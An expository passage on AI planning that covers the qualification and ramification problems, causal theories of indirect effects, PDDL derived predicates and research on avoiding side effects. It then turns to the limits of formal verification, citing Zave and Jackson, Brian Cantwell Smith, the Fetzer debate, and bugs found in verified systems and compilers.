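If somebody must supply the obstacles, it helps to be able to state many at once, because a list of individual obstacles quickly becomes too long to manage. Ginsberg and Smith illustrate this with a robot that is to move block A to the place where block B stands. The modeller writes that an occupied destination blocks the move. But if a rod joins A to B, like a dumbbell, B moves out of the way as A arrives, so the modeller must add an exception. If a third block, C, stands where B would end up, that exception needs an exception too. In the worst case, the number of such conditions grows exponentially with the complexity of the setting.

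They start instead from a *domain constraint*, a statement that holds in every possible state. In this example the constraint is that two blocks can't be in the same place. The program first ignores the constraint and works out everything that would move. Then it checks whether the result violates the constraint:

- If A and B are separate, both end up in B's old place, so the move is impossible.
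- If a rod joins them, B moves along and the places stay distinct, so the move is possible.
- If C stands in B's way, B and C end up in the same place, so the move is impossible.

One constraint covers all three cases, and the program can identify C as the cause. If nothing blocks the action, the check takes almost no extra time, because most of the work is computing the action's result, which the planner needs anyway.

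The modeller still has to say which constraints can block which actions. The fact that an engine can't run with a blocked exhaust doesn't determine whether turning the key does nothing or blows out the potato blocking the exhaust. Ginsberg and Smith note that a potato in an exhaust nozzle would hardly stop the space shuttle from taking off. Constraints that don't block an action can give it indirect effects. Some preconditions don't follow from any constraint in the model. For example, if the robot's arm can't lift a stack of blocks, the modeller has to state that separately or describe the physics of the arm.

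Thielscher objects that this is no longer quite McCarthy's problem, because a planner has to prove that preconditions derived from constraints hold, whereas McCarthy was concerned with conditions that a planner may take for granted. The objection seems right, but the method does make the list much shorter. In the vaccine delivery, a single constraint that nothing passes through a locked gate would cover driving, walking and pushing a trolley, although the modeller would still have to think of gates first.

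### The locked gate again

A modeller could add an escape clause to "drive": if the robot is at the store and nothing abnormal prevents driving, it gets to the clinic. Unlike the old description, this rule is true even on a day when the gate is locked. But to conclude that the plan will work, the program also has to assume by default that nothing abnormal prevents driving. On that day the assumption is false, so the error is now in the default instead of the action model.

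| Does the model mention the gate? | What the program has been told | Conclusion about the plan |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing | It will work |
| Yes, as a possible obstacle | Nothing | It will work |
| Yes, as a possible obstacle | The gate is locked | Withdrawn |

If the gate is in fact locked, the first two rows are both false acceptances. In the second row, default reasoning accepts the plan on the same information that led the conformant check to reject it. The default lets the robot make deliveries without someone inspecting the gate first, which is its purpose, but the program has not checked whether the gate is open.

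In the first row, a guard who knows that the gate is locked has no way to tell the program, because the model has no such fact and no rule connecting gates to driving. The guard could still report that something prevents driving today, and the program would withdraw its conclusion, but the guard would have had to work out that the gate matters to the plan. The program could not have asked about the gate or discovered it by reasoning further with the same vocabulary. McCarthy noted a milder form of this dependence, in which the results of circumscription vary with the predicates someone chooses to express the facts.

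### Likely plans and guaranteed plans

In *Planning Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock thinks searching for guarantees was a mistake from the start. He argues that plans sometimes fail because of false beliefs, but much more often because of incomplete ones. He gives no figures, but the claim fits ordinary experience. Someone who drives to a shop and finds it closed for stocktaking usually had true beliefs about the route, the car and the normal opening hours.

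The difference between false and incomplete beliefs is easy to miss in a formal model, because the completeness assumption turns gaps in the modeller's knowledge into errors.

Pollock's own example is feeding his cat. He opens a can, puts the food in a bowl and puts the bowl in front of the cat. This won't work if the cat is chasing a mouse, is comatose or is frightened by the dishwasher, and he could extend the list forever. People feed their cats anyway, because they want plans that are likely to succeed and don't insist on a guarantee. He argues that this part of the qualification problem would become much less serious if designers of planners also aimed for likely success.

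On this view, a plan that is valid in the model has *defeasible* support, meaning support that justifies a conclusion until further information defeats it. Pollock gives such reasons a strength. If someone observes a fact now, the strength of the reason to believe that it still holds after a time $\Delta t$ is

$$2\,(\rho^{\Delta t} - 0.5)$$

where $\rho$ is a constant a little below 1. With $\rho = 0.999$, the strength is about 0.81 after 100 units of time and reaches zero after about 693. A robot that saw the gate open a minute ago has a good reason to plan on driving through it. If it last saw the gate open yesterday evening, the reason may be too weak to act on.

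Treating a valid plan this way is more honest than calling it guaranteed, and it lets a reviewer ask how strong the support is. But the formula applies only to facts the robot can represent, and no similar formula measures how likely the model is to have left out something important.

Pollock also sees a difficulty that remains even if plans need only be likely to work. The operator of a conventional planner must choose beforehand which qualifications to include, but which ones matter depends on the plan, so the operator must already have more or less solved the planning problem. Pollock wants planning to alternate with reasoning about the world, so that a partial plan raises factual questions. In the vaccine delivery, a planner that got as far as "drive" might check what lies between the store and the clinic. This could well reveal the gate, as long as the planner can use knowledge from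 outside the original action model.

### Most actions work

One might object that the qualification problem is exaggerated because default assumptions rarely fail. Cars nearly always start, boats usually get across and cats get fed, although nobody has ever written down a complete list of preconditions for these actions.

This is a good reply in a familiar setting. Suppose the vaccine robot has made 300 deliveries from the same store without a failure. If each delivery independently had a 1% chance of failing, a run like that would happen only about 5% of the time. The real failure rate is therefore probably below 1%. That rate covers failures from all causes, including locked gates, fallen trees and things no one has imagined, whether or not the model mentions them.

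All of that evidence comes from the deliveries, though, not the validator. It applies to future deliveries only if they resemble the past ones. If the 300 trips all took place on weekdays and the caretaker locks the gate on Sundays, the first Sunday delivery will fail. At a new store the robot has no delivery record, but the validator still returns "valid".

A long plan can also be likely to fail even when each of its actions rarely does. If each action works 99% of the time, independently of the rest, a plan of three actions succeeds about 97% of the time and a plan of a hundred actions about 37% of the time. People complete long plans in everyday life partly because they notice when a step has gone wrong and do something else, which a fixed sequence of actions does not allow.

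## Missing effects: the ramification problem

When the vaccine robot stops at a locked gate, somebody soon finds out that the model lacked a precondition. If the model omits an effect, such as the cooling unit losing power, the error may go unnoticed because the robot still finishes its delivery.

Leaving facts out of an action's description is normally useful, because it lets STRIPS avoid the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Ordinary logic needs about one statement for every pair of an action and a fact it doesn't change, so a model with 100 actions and 1,000 facts needs close to 100,000.

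The STRIPS shortcut works only if an action's description lists everything the action changes, and some changes are several steps removed from the action. In *Ramification and Causality*, Thielscher (1997) gives an example in which flipping a light switch turns off a bulb, so somebody in the dark room walks into a chair, which falls into a television set, which implodes and sets off the fire alarm. He suggests, as a rough guide, that one step of a model should cover whatever happens until somebody has the chance to intervene, for example by catching the chair.

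The *ramification problem* is that nobody can sensibly list all these indirect effects action by action. Ginsberg and Smith credit the name to Finger. Thielscher points out that Finger's 1987 thesis was actually about how a planner can narrow its search by using the logical consequences of a goal. Finger called these consequences ramifications, and other researchers then borrowed the word for the problem of indirect effects.

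Part of the difficulty is the number of cases. Suppose a master switch serves *n* circuits, each with its own switch and bulb. Thielscher's basic notation has no conditional effects, so a full account of flipping the master switch needs a separate description for every combination of switch positions, which is $2^{n+1}$ in all, or 2,048 for ten circuits. Conditional effects would shorten the list, but a modeller who adds a bulb would still have to recheck every action that might light it.

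### Changing as little as possible

An obvious remedy is to state the connection once, as a domain constraint (also called a state constraint), and let a program work out what follows. Thielscher's example is a lamp that is on exactly when two switches are both closed:

$$\text{switch 1 closed} \wedge \text{switch 2 closed} \leftrightarrow \text{lamp on}$$

At the start, switch 1 is open, switch 2 is closed and the lamp is off. Then somebody closes switch 1. If nothing else changes, both switches are closed and the lamp is off, which breaks the constraint. So something else must change, and it seems natural to change as little as possible. Switch 1 is closed in four states.

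| Switch 2 | Lamp | Satisfies the constraint? | Changes besides switch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Off | No | None |
| Closed | On | Yes | Lamp |
| Open | Off | Yes | Switch 2 |
| Open | On | No | Lamp and switch 2 |

In the second row, the lamp comes on, as it should. In the third row, switch 2 jumps open by itself and the lamp stays dark. Each outcome involves one extra change, so the principle of minimal change permits both.

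The same thing happens in a room that Ginsberg and Smith describe. Two ducts ventilate the room, anything standing on a duct blocks it, and the room is stuffy exactly when both are blocked. A plant stands on one duct. If somebody puts the television on the other, the room should become stuffy. But Ginsberg and Smith define the possible results of an action as those that keep as many old facts as they can, and by that definition the room may also stay fresh because the plant has left its duct. This outcome gives up more facts, but it keeps the fact that the room is fresh, which the stuffy outcome gives up, so neither rules the other out. The program accepts only what is true in both outcomes, so it can't conclude that the room is stuffy.

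Some researchers tried ranking facts by how readily they change, so that an indirect effect would change a lamp rather than a switch. Thielscher objects that some facts don't fit any single rank. For example, one switch can move another through a relay, so a rule that switches never change indirectly would be wrong in some circuits.

### Adding a direction

The lamp constraint holds in every possible state, but it doesn't specify the direction of causation. Somebody who sees that switch 1 is closed and the lamp is dark can conclude that switch 2 is open, but the dark lamp doesn't cause switch 2 to open.

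In the mid-1990s several researchers added the missing direction. *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* (Lin, 1995) introduced Caused(*p*, *v*, *s*), which means that something causes the statement *p* to have the truth value *v* in state *s*. A modeller can then write both direct effects, such as the action "load" causing a gun to be loaded, and indirect effects, such as a switch in the up position causing a lamp to be on.

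In the same year Norman McCain and Hudson Turner proposed causal rules that a program may use in one direction only, from cause to effect. They also required a cause for every change. Let $S$ be the old state, $E$ the action's direct effects and $C$ the set of causal rules. As Thielscher restates their definition, $T$ is a possible next state if

$$T = \{\, \ell : (S \cap T) \cup E \vdash_C \ell \,\}$$

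where $\ell$ stands for a fact or its negation. In words, $T$ must contain exactly what follows, by the causal rules, from the action's direct effects together with everything that stayed the same.

In the lamp example, the main rule is that two closed switches cause the lamp to be on. In the outcome where the lamp comes on, switch 2 has stayed closed and the action has closed switch 1, so the rule yields "lamp on" and the outcome passes. In the other outcome, the lamp stays off and switch 2 opens. No rule causes switch 2 to open when the lamp is off and switch 1 is closed, so that outcome fails.

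Thielscher's own method is more procedural. The modeller supplies *causal relationships*, such as "closing switch 1 causes the lamp to come on if switch 2 is closed". The program applies the action's direct effects, then applies causal relationships one at a time until the state satisfies every constraint. It keeps a list of the changes made so far and may use a relationship only if its cause is on that list.

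| Stage | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Lamp | Changes so far | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Open | Closed | Off | None | Satisfied |
| After the direct effect | Closed | Closed | Off | Switch 1 closed | Broken |
| After one causal relationship | Closed | Closed | On | Switch 1 closed, lamp on | Satisfied |

No relationship leads from switch 1 to switch 2, so switch 2 stays where it is. Thielscher proves that this procedure finds every next state that McCain and Turner's definition permits.

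The list of changes matters when two actions lead to the same intermediate state. Suppose a spring connects two switches so that they can't both stay closed. If one is closed and somebody closes the other, both are closed in the intermediate state. The switch that was already closed should then pop open, but the intermediate state doesn't show which one that was.

A program can generate the causal relationships from the constraints and a list of which facts may directly influence which others, so modellers don't have to write them all by hand. For the lamp, the list has one entry from each switch to the lamp. For the master switch with *n* circuits, 4*n* relationships replace the $2^{n+1}$ descriptions, so ten circuits need only 40. A new constraint adds relationships without changing the existing ones.

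### When a constraint forbids the action

As the rule about blocked exhausts showed, a constraint can also forbid an action, and its logical formula doesn't determine whether it does that or adds indirect effects. Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter examined this double role in 1994.

Thielscher illustrates this with a turkey and the constraint that anything walking is alive. Shooting a walking turkey kills it and, because of the constraint, indirectly stops it walking. Enticing a turkey makes it walk, so the constraint should forbid enticing a dead one. Yet both actions lead to the same intermediate state, in which the turkey is dead and walking. Under minimal change, enticing a dead turkey brings it back to life, because that is the only way to have it walking without breaking the constraint.

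Causal relationships give the right answer in both cases. The modeller records that being alive or dead can influence walking, but not the reverse. After the shot, "dead" is on the list of changes, so the program can apply "death causes walking to stop". After the enticement, the only change on the list is "walking", and no relationship has walking as its cause. The program can't reach a state that satisfies the constraint, so it treats the action as impossible.

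This makes the verdict depend on both the constraints and the modeller's list of influences. Suppose a modeller includes the lamp constraint but forgets that switches influence lamps. Closing switch 1 then has no possible next state, so a validator will reject a plan that would have worked. If the modeller forgets the constraint instead, the validator will accept a plan that relies on the lamp staying dark.

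### Derived predicates in PDDL

PDDL handles indirect effects through *derived predicates*, which express facts that no action may add or delete. The planner or validator derives these facts anew in every state, using rules called *axioms*, and treats any it can't derive as false.

*In Defense of PDDL Axioms* (Thiébaux, Hoffmann and Nebel, 2005) uses the example of a power network in which a fault has cut off some customers. Opening or closing one switch can affect lines far away, so finding out which lines have power requires tracing paths through the network. A modeller can do this simply with a rule that refers to itself, for example that a line has power if a closed switch connects it to a source or to another line that has power. Thiébaux et al. see no intuitive way to write this inside the description of the "close switch" action.

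Preconditions and goals may mention derived facts, but the initial state and the effects of actions may not. In the lamp example, the switch positions would be basic facts and the state of the light would be a derived fact, so the rules could never change a switch's position. This is less flexible than the causal theories, in which an action can change a fact directly on one occasion and indirectly on another.

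The original PDDL included derived predicates, but no competition used them and the 2002 version dropped them. Critics complained that their meaning was unclear, and others preferred to *compile them away*, or translate them into ordinary preconditions, effects and actions. Thiébaux and colleagues gave derived predicates a precise meaning and proved that any such translation makes either the model or the shortest plans grow exponentially in the worst case. The proof assumes that the complexity classes EXPTIME and PSPACE are different, as most researchers believe. A problem with derived predicates can encode any question that a program can answer in exponential time, even if a single action solves the problem, whereas finding a plan of polynomial length without derived predicates takes only a polynomial amount of memory.

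The extra power comes from rules that refer to themselves, directly or through other rules. Modellers can compile away all other rules without lengthening the plans. Derived predicates returned in the 2004 competition, largely because of these results.

A correct translation requires more space and time but doesn't change which problems have solutions. An earlier translation, published by Gazen and Knoblock in 1997, could change which problems have solutions. It turned each rule into an extra action that the planner could use when it needed the derived fact. Thiébaux and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small example. An action makes *a* true, a rule makes *b* true whenever *a* is, and the goal is to have *a* without *b*. No plan can achieve this. But in the translated model the action on its own is a valid plan, because nothing forces the planner to apply the rule, which would make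 *b* true and violate the goal.

Their own translation makes the planner apply all the relevant rules before it continues, which makes plans longer. They also built derived predicates into the planner FF and compared it with the original FF on translated problems. The extended planner was significantly faster on five of six kinds of block-stacking problem.

### The cooling unit again

With derived predicates, a modeller can fix the vaccine model without touching the description of "drive". "Crate cold" becomes a derived fact, and two rules are enough:

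- The crate has power if it is in the store, or if the robot is holding it there.
- The crate is cold if it has power.

| After | Basic facts | Crate has power | Crate cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | robot at store, crate at store | Yes | Yes |
| Load | robot at store, holding | Yes | Yes |
| Drive | robot at clinic, holding | No | No |
| Unload | robot at clinic, crate at clinic | No | No |

The last state lacks a goal fact, so the validator rejects the plan. Without the two rules it accepts the same three actions, and more computing time would make no difference, because nothing in that model connects driving with temperature. Thielscher makes this point in a footnote, where he calls it obvious. Nobody can expect a program to derive an indirect effect if the model contains nothing that hints at it. (A modeller who suspects an effect without being sure of it can list it as possible, which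 calls for a different check.)

A model can also include the rule in the wrong form. Suppose the clinic has a socket, and the modeller adds that a crate in the clinic has power. Derived facts depend only on the current state, so the crate stops being cold on the road and becomes cold again when the robot unloads it. The validator accepts the plan, although the vaccine has been warming for the whole journey. A causal relationship from losing power to becoming warm would avoid this, because the crate would stay warm until something in the model cooled it.

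Another way to catch the problem is to forbid the crate from ever being warm. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies requirements like this, where a condition must stay false throughout a plan. Its planner learns to recognise states from which the condition can no longer be avoided, and in a large experiment its techniques often beat simpler ones. Validation is easier because it only involves checking the condition in each state the plan passes through. This approach works only if someone has identified the harm beforehand.

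### Harm that the goal doesn't mention

The vaccine's temperature is at least part of the goal, but plans also have effects that people care about and the goal leaves out. A plan with such effects can be valid in the model and achieve its goal in the world, so it isn't a false acceptance, but it may still be one that nobody would want a robot to carry out.

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, consider harm of this sort when the model is correct and only the goal is incomplete. They call any change that a plan makes a *side effect* if the goal didn't explicitly ask for it, and they define three types:

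- A *fluent side effect* is a changed fact that the goal didn't ask to change. ("Fluent" is a technical word for a fact that can change.)
- A *goal side effect* occurs if another agent could have achieved some goal before the plan but can't afterwards.
- A *policy side effect* occurs if another agent's particular way of achieving a goal no longer works, even if some other way does.

Suppose the vaccine robot has a key and the gate starts locked. The robot opens the gate, loads the crate, drives to the clinic and unloads. It achieves its goal but leaves the store unlocked all night. This plan has four fluent side effects: the gate is unlocked, the robot is at the clinic, the robot is no longer at the store, and the crate is no longer at the store. If the model also has actions for driving back and locking the gate, the plan with the fewest side effects uses both, and its only side effect is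 that the crate is no longer at the store. But if the modeller had treated unlocking the gate as part of driving, with no fact to record it, the count would include the three harmless changes but not the unlocked gate.

Counting changed facts is also crude because it doesn't account for whether anyone minds the changes. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, a robot truck that leaks oil wherever it goes has to reach a factory, and animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck's direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three cells, and with a better plan it blocks only one goal, although the raccoon has to find a new path to the fountain.

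To find such plans, Klassen and colleagues turn the task into an ordinary planning problem with costs. After the robot achieves its goal, the planner must also check every fact that isn't part of the goal. Each changed fact adds 1 to the plan's cost, so the lowest-cost plan changes the fewest facts. To protect other agents' goals, the planner copies the state at the end of the robot's plan, works out from there whether each agent can achieve its goal, and restores the copy before moving to the next agent. Each goal that an agent can't achieve adds to the cost.

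Klassen and colleagues tested this on twelve problems. Ordinary plans blocked other agents' goals in five, three of which were versions of one problem with different numbers of irrelevant objects. Plans designed to protect those goals blocked none of them in four of the five problems, and blocked one instead of three in the truck problem. Changing as few facts as possible was less reliable. It left all three animal goals blocked, and in another problem the ordinary plan changed six facts and blocked no goals, while the plan that changed only two facts blocked one. Ordinary planning took about half a second per problem, and the other methods took between 5 and 164 seconds. The researchers warn that the results depend heavily on the choice of problems.

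Their method assumes that somebody has listed the goals worth protecting and that other agents act only after the robot has finished. It also needs a model detailed enough to show, for instance, whether a vase is broken. Hand-written planning models often lack symbols for side effects because their writers had one task in mind. Models learned from data might have larger vocabularies, which would make more side effects visible. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* argues that incomplete goals may therefore become an important problem for future planners of this type.

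### Learning about side effects from feedback

The model is often incomplete too. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) lists the qualification and ramification problems among the reasons models lack relevant details. It describes a self-driving car that drives fast through puddles and soaks pedestrians, which is the best plan if only travel time counts. A real robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, spreading the mess around the house.

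Side effects that stop a robot from finishing its task are relatively easy to identify. Those that don't interfere with the task, such as getting pedestrians wet, are typically harder to find during design. Sensors don't necessarily help, because a robot may detect a scratch it has made on a wall without having any information that people dislike scratches.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, propose letting the robot learn about side effects after people have started using it. In their main example, a robot pushes a box across a room as fast as it can and dirties a rug, which its model doesn't treat as a problem. The robot collects feedback, learns to predict a penalty for each action in each state, and plans again. Its task still comes first, but the user allows some loss of performance, called *slack*,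 to reduce the penalty. If $V^*$ is the best expected reward for the task and $\hat{V}^*$ is the best without any action that causes a side effect, the smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether is

$$\delta = |V^* - \hat{V}^*|$$

If every route crosses the rug, no amount of slack is enough, and the robot can only limit the damage.

In simulations of box-pushing and driving, how well feedback worked depended on its form. Corrections to the robot's actions worked with few samples when side effects were avoidable. Asking for approval of randomly chosen actions worked well after about 500 samples if the person rejected every action with a side effect, but less well if the person allowed mild side effects. Demonstrations of the task didn't always help, because they gave no information about states the demonstrator never visited. The experiments used simulated people and covered only side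 effects that occur immediately, every time, and aren't dangerous.

The robot also needs a description of the world detailed enough to learn from. In the box-pushing simulation, it learned from two facts: whether it was pushing the box and what kind of surface it was on. Without the surface type, the robot could not distinguish pushing the box over the rug from pushing it over bare floor, and could learn at best an average penalty for pushing boxes.

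For robots whose models may be too limited for this, Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest changing the surroundings instead. They cite Amazon, which covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare for its robots. In their method, the robot shares examples of its planned routes, a person who knows about the side effects makes small changes to the environment, and the robot plans again. The robot's model needs no new facts, but the surroundings must be alterable, and the person must be able to predict from a few sample routes what the robot will do elsewhere. The store's staff could protect the vaccine in the same way by fitting every crate with a charged battery, if somebody has noticed the crates arriving warm.

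## How plans and programs that passed formal checks have failed

The locked gate and the warm vaccine are made-up examples. Few people have published investigations of real plans that passed a validator and then failed, so most of the evidence comes from *formal verification*, a neighbouring field in which people prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Like plan validation, these proofs depend on assumptions about the world, and researchers have closely studied what happens when those assumptions are wrong.

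### A turnstile at the zoo

In *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson separate three kinds of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines briefly for students. A *requirement* is what the customer wants to be true of the world. A *specification* is what the machine has to do at the points where it touches the world. A *domain assumption* is something the developers take to be true of the world whatever the machine does. Zave and Jackson's schema connects them:

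$$K, S \vdash R$$

$K$ stands for the domain assumptions, $S$ for the specification and $R$ for the requirement, and the symbol between them means that $R$ follows logically from $K$ and $S$ together. A correct proof guarantees the requirement only if the domain assumptions are true and the machine meets its specification.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, work through the example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The customer wants entries never to exceed payments. The computer that controls the turnstile can't detect an entry, and it can't make anybody pay. It receives a signal when a coin drops and another when a visitor pushes the barrier part of the way round, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. To get from there to the requirement, the developers need to know some things about turnstiles:

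- A visitor enters only after pushing the barrier, and the next visitor can't push until the first has entered.
- Nobody can push the barrier while it is locked.

Suppose the software keeps the barrier locked whenever there have been as many pushes as coins, and the lock always closes before the next visitor can push. Then

$$\text{entries} \le \text{pushes} \le \text{coins}$$

The first inequality follows from the first assumption, and the second follows from the other assumptions and the software. If a small child crawls under the barrier, the zoo loses an entrance fee even though the proof is still correct and the software still meets its specification.

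Jackson and Zave don't know what the turnstile does if it receives two "lock" signals in a row. It might ignore the second one or break. So the assumption they put into $K$ covers only sequences in which "unlock" and "lock" alternate. They also use separate documents to describe how the world is and how the customer would like it to be. If any of their assumptions were false, a person standing at the turnstile could see that.

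Plan validation fits the same schema. The action model and the initial state are $K$, the plan is $S$ and the goal is $R$. But much of $K$ is the completeness assumption, which modellers don't write down, so a person at the gate outside the vaccine store has no written statement to check against what they see. Zave later wrote that, for requirements, the environment is not just the most important thing but "the only thing". That is a little strong for planning, where the steps have to be right too, but a validator already checks the steps.

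### Smith and the moonrise

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe the report, partly because the system was new and partly because Khrushchev was in New York.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argues that a proof of correctness would not have prevented this incident. Nobody had proved the warning system correct, but a proof would only have compared the program with a specification. The designers didn't think of the moon when they wrote the program and had no reason to think of it when they wrote the specification, so the program would have matched the specification despite the omission.

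Smith argues that a program reasons using a simplified model but acts on the real world. A program that calculates drug doses has to include the patient's weight and leave out other properties, because a model that included everything would be useless. But the injection goes into the actual patient, with whatever properties the model left out. A proof relates the program to the model, and mathematicians have a well-developed theory of that relation. Smith says that nobody has a theory of how the model relates to the world. He therefore wanted computer scientists to call these proofs of *relative consistency* instead of proofs of "correctness".

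Smith's second complaint is that a specification can fail to express what its writer wanted, even when it makes no false assumption about the world. Suppose a specification asks for two numbers $A$ and $B$ such that $A \times B = C$. Somebody writes a program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. They add the condition that neither number may be 1, and now it returns −1 and −14. The vaccine plan had the same problem, because its goal didn't mention leaving the store locked. The moonrise is different, because everybody involved wanted the right thing (a warning when missiles were coming) and the model was wrong about what produces radar echoes.

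Smith sees some value in proofs, because trying to construct one makes people spell out their model, and they often find mistakes as they do so. He also thinks that simulation doesn't avoid the problem, because a simulation runs on a model too. In his view, people are willing to rely on a program because it has been used for a long time in the setting it was built for. The vaccine robot's 300 successful deliveries are the same sort of evidence, and he worried about missile defence because nobody could ever collect such evidence there.

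The argument's weakness is that it applies equally to every model, even though Smith accepts that people can model warehouse inventories far better than negotiations. We therefore can't use it to judge how much a given proof is worth. The argument also applies to people. Smith thought that a person with a few seconds to decide whether to launch would be in no better position than a computer, so he suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

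### Fetzer and his critics

Three years later the philosopher James Fetzer, in *Program Verification* (1988), made a related argument that annoyed many more people. He disputed a claim by Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field, that all the consequences of running a program can in principle be deduced from its text. Fetzer said that deduction can settle questions about algorithms, which are abstract, but not about what happens when a physical machine runs a program. A chip may overheat, for example, and we know how chips behave only from experience. He concluded that verification could not guarantee performance with complete reliability, even in theory.

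Ten researchers wrote to the journal that had published Fetzer's article. Their letter, printed with his answer in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee, that many papers carefully set out the limits of proofs, and that Fetzer seemed not to know about work on verified compilers, operating systems and hardware. They also read him as concluding that verification is useless. Fetzer answered that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had claimed the kind of certainty he was attacking. He denied having called verification useless, and said he objected to people pursuing it in the false belief that it can guarantee how a program performs. His denial seems to be right, since one can think a method is worth using without thinking it completely reliable.

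*Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a 1989 paper by the logician Jon Barwise, collects some calmer replies. William Bevier and two colleagues argued that at the level of single logic gates, the difference between a physical gate and its mathematical counterpart is too small to matter. They added that anyone who denied that the two are related would have to give up physics as well. Barwise agreed that applied mathematics always has a gap between the model and the thing modeled. He thought that people on the verification side often forgot this difference, a mistake he called the Fallacy of Identification. But he considered the models used for programs and computers "in above average shape", because people built the machines and know how they work.

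This is a good answer to Fetzer but a much weaker one to Smith. Engineers make chips to match the logic gates in the design and discard the ones that don't, but they can't do this with the world outside the machine, such as the moon in Smith's radar example. For a vaccine robot, the answer applies to the motor controller but not to the road to the clinic.

John McCarthy, who had named the qualification problem, also drafted a reply, *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989). He imagines an airport control program that receives requests to land, puts the aircraft in order, and clears each one after the previous aircraft has left the runway. Whether the program gives the right instructions can be settled mathematically from its text. Safe landings also depend on the sensors, the radio, the pilots' obedience and the absence of aircraft that aren't using the system. McCarthy named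 these two kinds of specification after a distinction in the philosophy of language between commanding somebody to do something and getting them to do it. With a theory of pilots and aircraft, one could prove that the right instructions lead to safe landings, but the conclusion would depend on the theory, just as Zave and Jackson's requirement depends on $K$.

McCarthy thought that discussion of programs that deal with the world was "doomed to confusion" without some such distinction, and the quarrel over Fetzer supports his view. Once each side had explained itself, they didn't disagree much about what a proof covers. The blogger egdaylight quotes a later column by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who had signed the letter, which makes the same point as Smith: formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". The two sides still disagreed about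 how much trouble the uncovered part causes in practice, and answering that question required looking for bugs.

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with computer-checked proofs. A distributed system is a set of programs on different computers that cooperate over a network. The researchers read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned incorrect results to clients.

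The locations of the bugs matter more than their number. In a mailing-list discussion of the study, Faria (2017) quotes a passage that places them at the boundary between the verified parts and everything else. They were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system and the network. The researchers found none in the protocols, the rules by which the computers cooperate, although they searched for more than eight months and looked for protocol bugs in particular.

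Lecture notes from MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* explain how a formally verified system can still fail. The system still relies on an unverified operating system to send its messages, and on people to run the proof tools properly. Its specification may also be too weak. For example, if the specification doesn't forbid carrying out the same request twice, a system can meet it and still pay a bill twice.

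A shim-layer bug makes what Zave and Jackson call a domain assumption false, because the code around the verified program doesn't behave as the proof assumes. The 16 bugs in three research systems came from the model of the program's surroundings, the specification or the unverified code, and none came from the part that had a proof.

The study also contrasts this record with known bugs in unverified distributed systems, which do include protocol bugs. Jones (2017), in the same mailing-list discussion, objects that the right comparison is which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of effort, and that the unverified systems may have been built with less care. The study can't answer this fair objection, but it does give good evidence for the narrower claim that these proofs ruled out the kinds of bugs they were meant to rule out.

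Programmers can also prove something about a design and then write the code by hand. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* discusses this for Raft, a widely used protocol for keeping several computers in agreement. Antithesis argues that the code is only as solid as its programmers' assumptions, even if the design was verified. The company sells software testing, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it also concedes that there would be many more bugs without a formal specification to start from.

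### Bugs in a verified compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. A bug in the compiler can make a correct program do the wrong thing. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C test programs. If two compilers turn the same program into code that gives different answers, at least one of them is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed at least once and silently produced wrong code at least once.

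The compiler CompCert comes with a machine-checked proof covering most of its translation. The blog post *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the researchers who tested it with Csmith, a tool for finding compiler bugs. CompCert had none of the bugs they had found in the middle stages of all the other compilers, where most optimising takes place. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith couldn't find any wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time.

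The earlier errors in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover, such as the first stage, which reads the source code. Yang and colleagues also describe a case that looks very much like a missing precondition. CompCert sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits that the processor allows. The formal description of the processor lacked this limit because CompCert's developers assumed that the program that processes CompCert's output would catch any number that was too large. It did, so nobody got a faulty program. A gap in a model can be harmless if something outside the model covers it, but the proof would have succeeded even if nothing had caught these numbers.

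Six years of random testing can't show that CompCert has no errors left. But the comparison is unusually clean because the same tool tested all the compilers in the same way, and it found no bugs in the part of CompCert that had a proof.

### A proof about Wi-Fi

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges messages with the router to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 researchers proved that this exchange, called a handshake, keeps the key secret and confirms who is taking part. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could interfere with the handshake so that a device installed a key it was already using. Reinstalling the key reset some counters, and the encryption is safe only if these never repeat under the same key. The attacker could then read the traffic in some cases.

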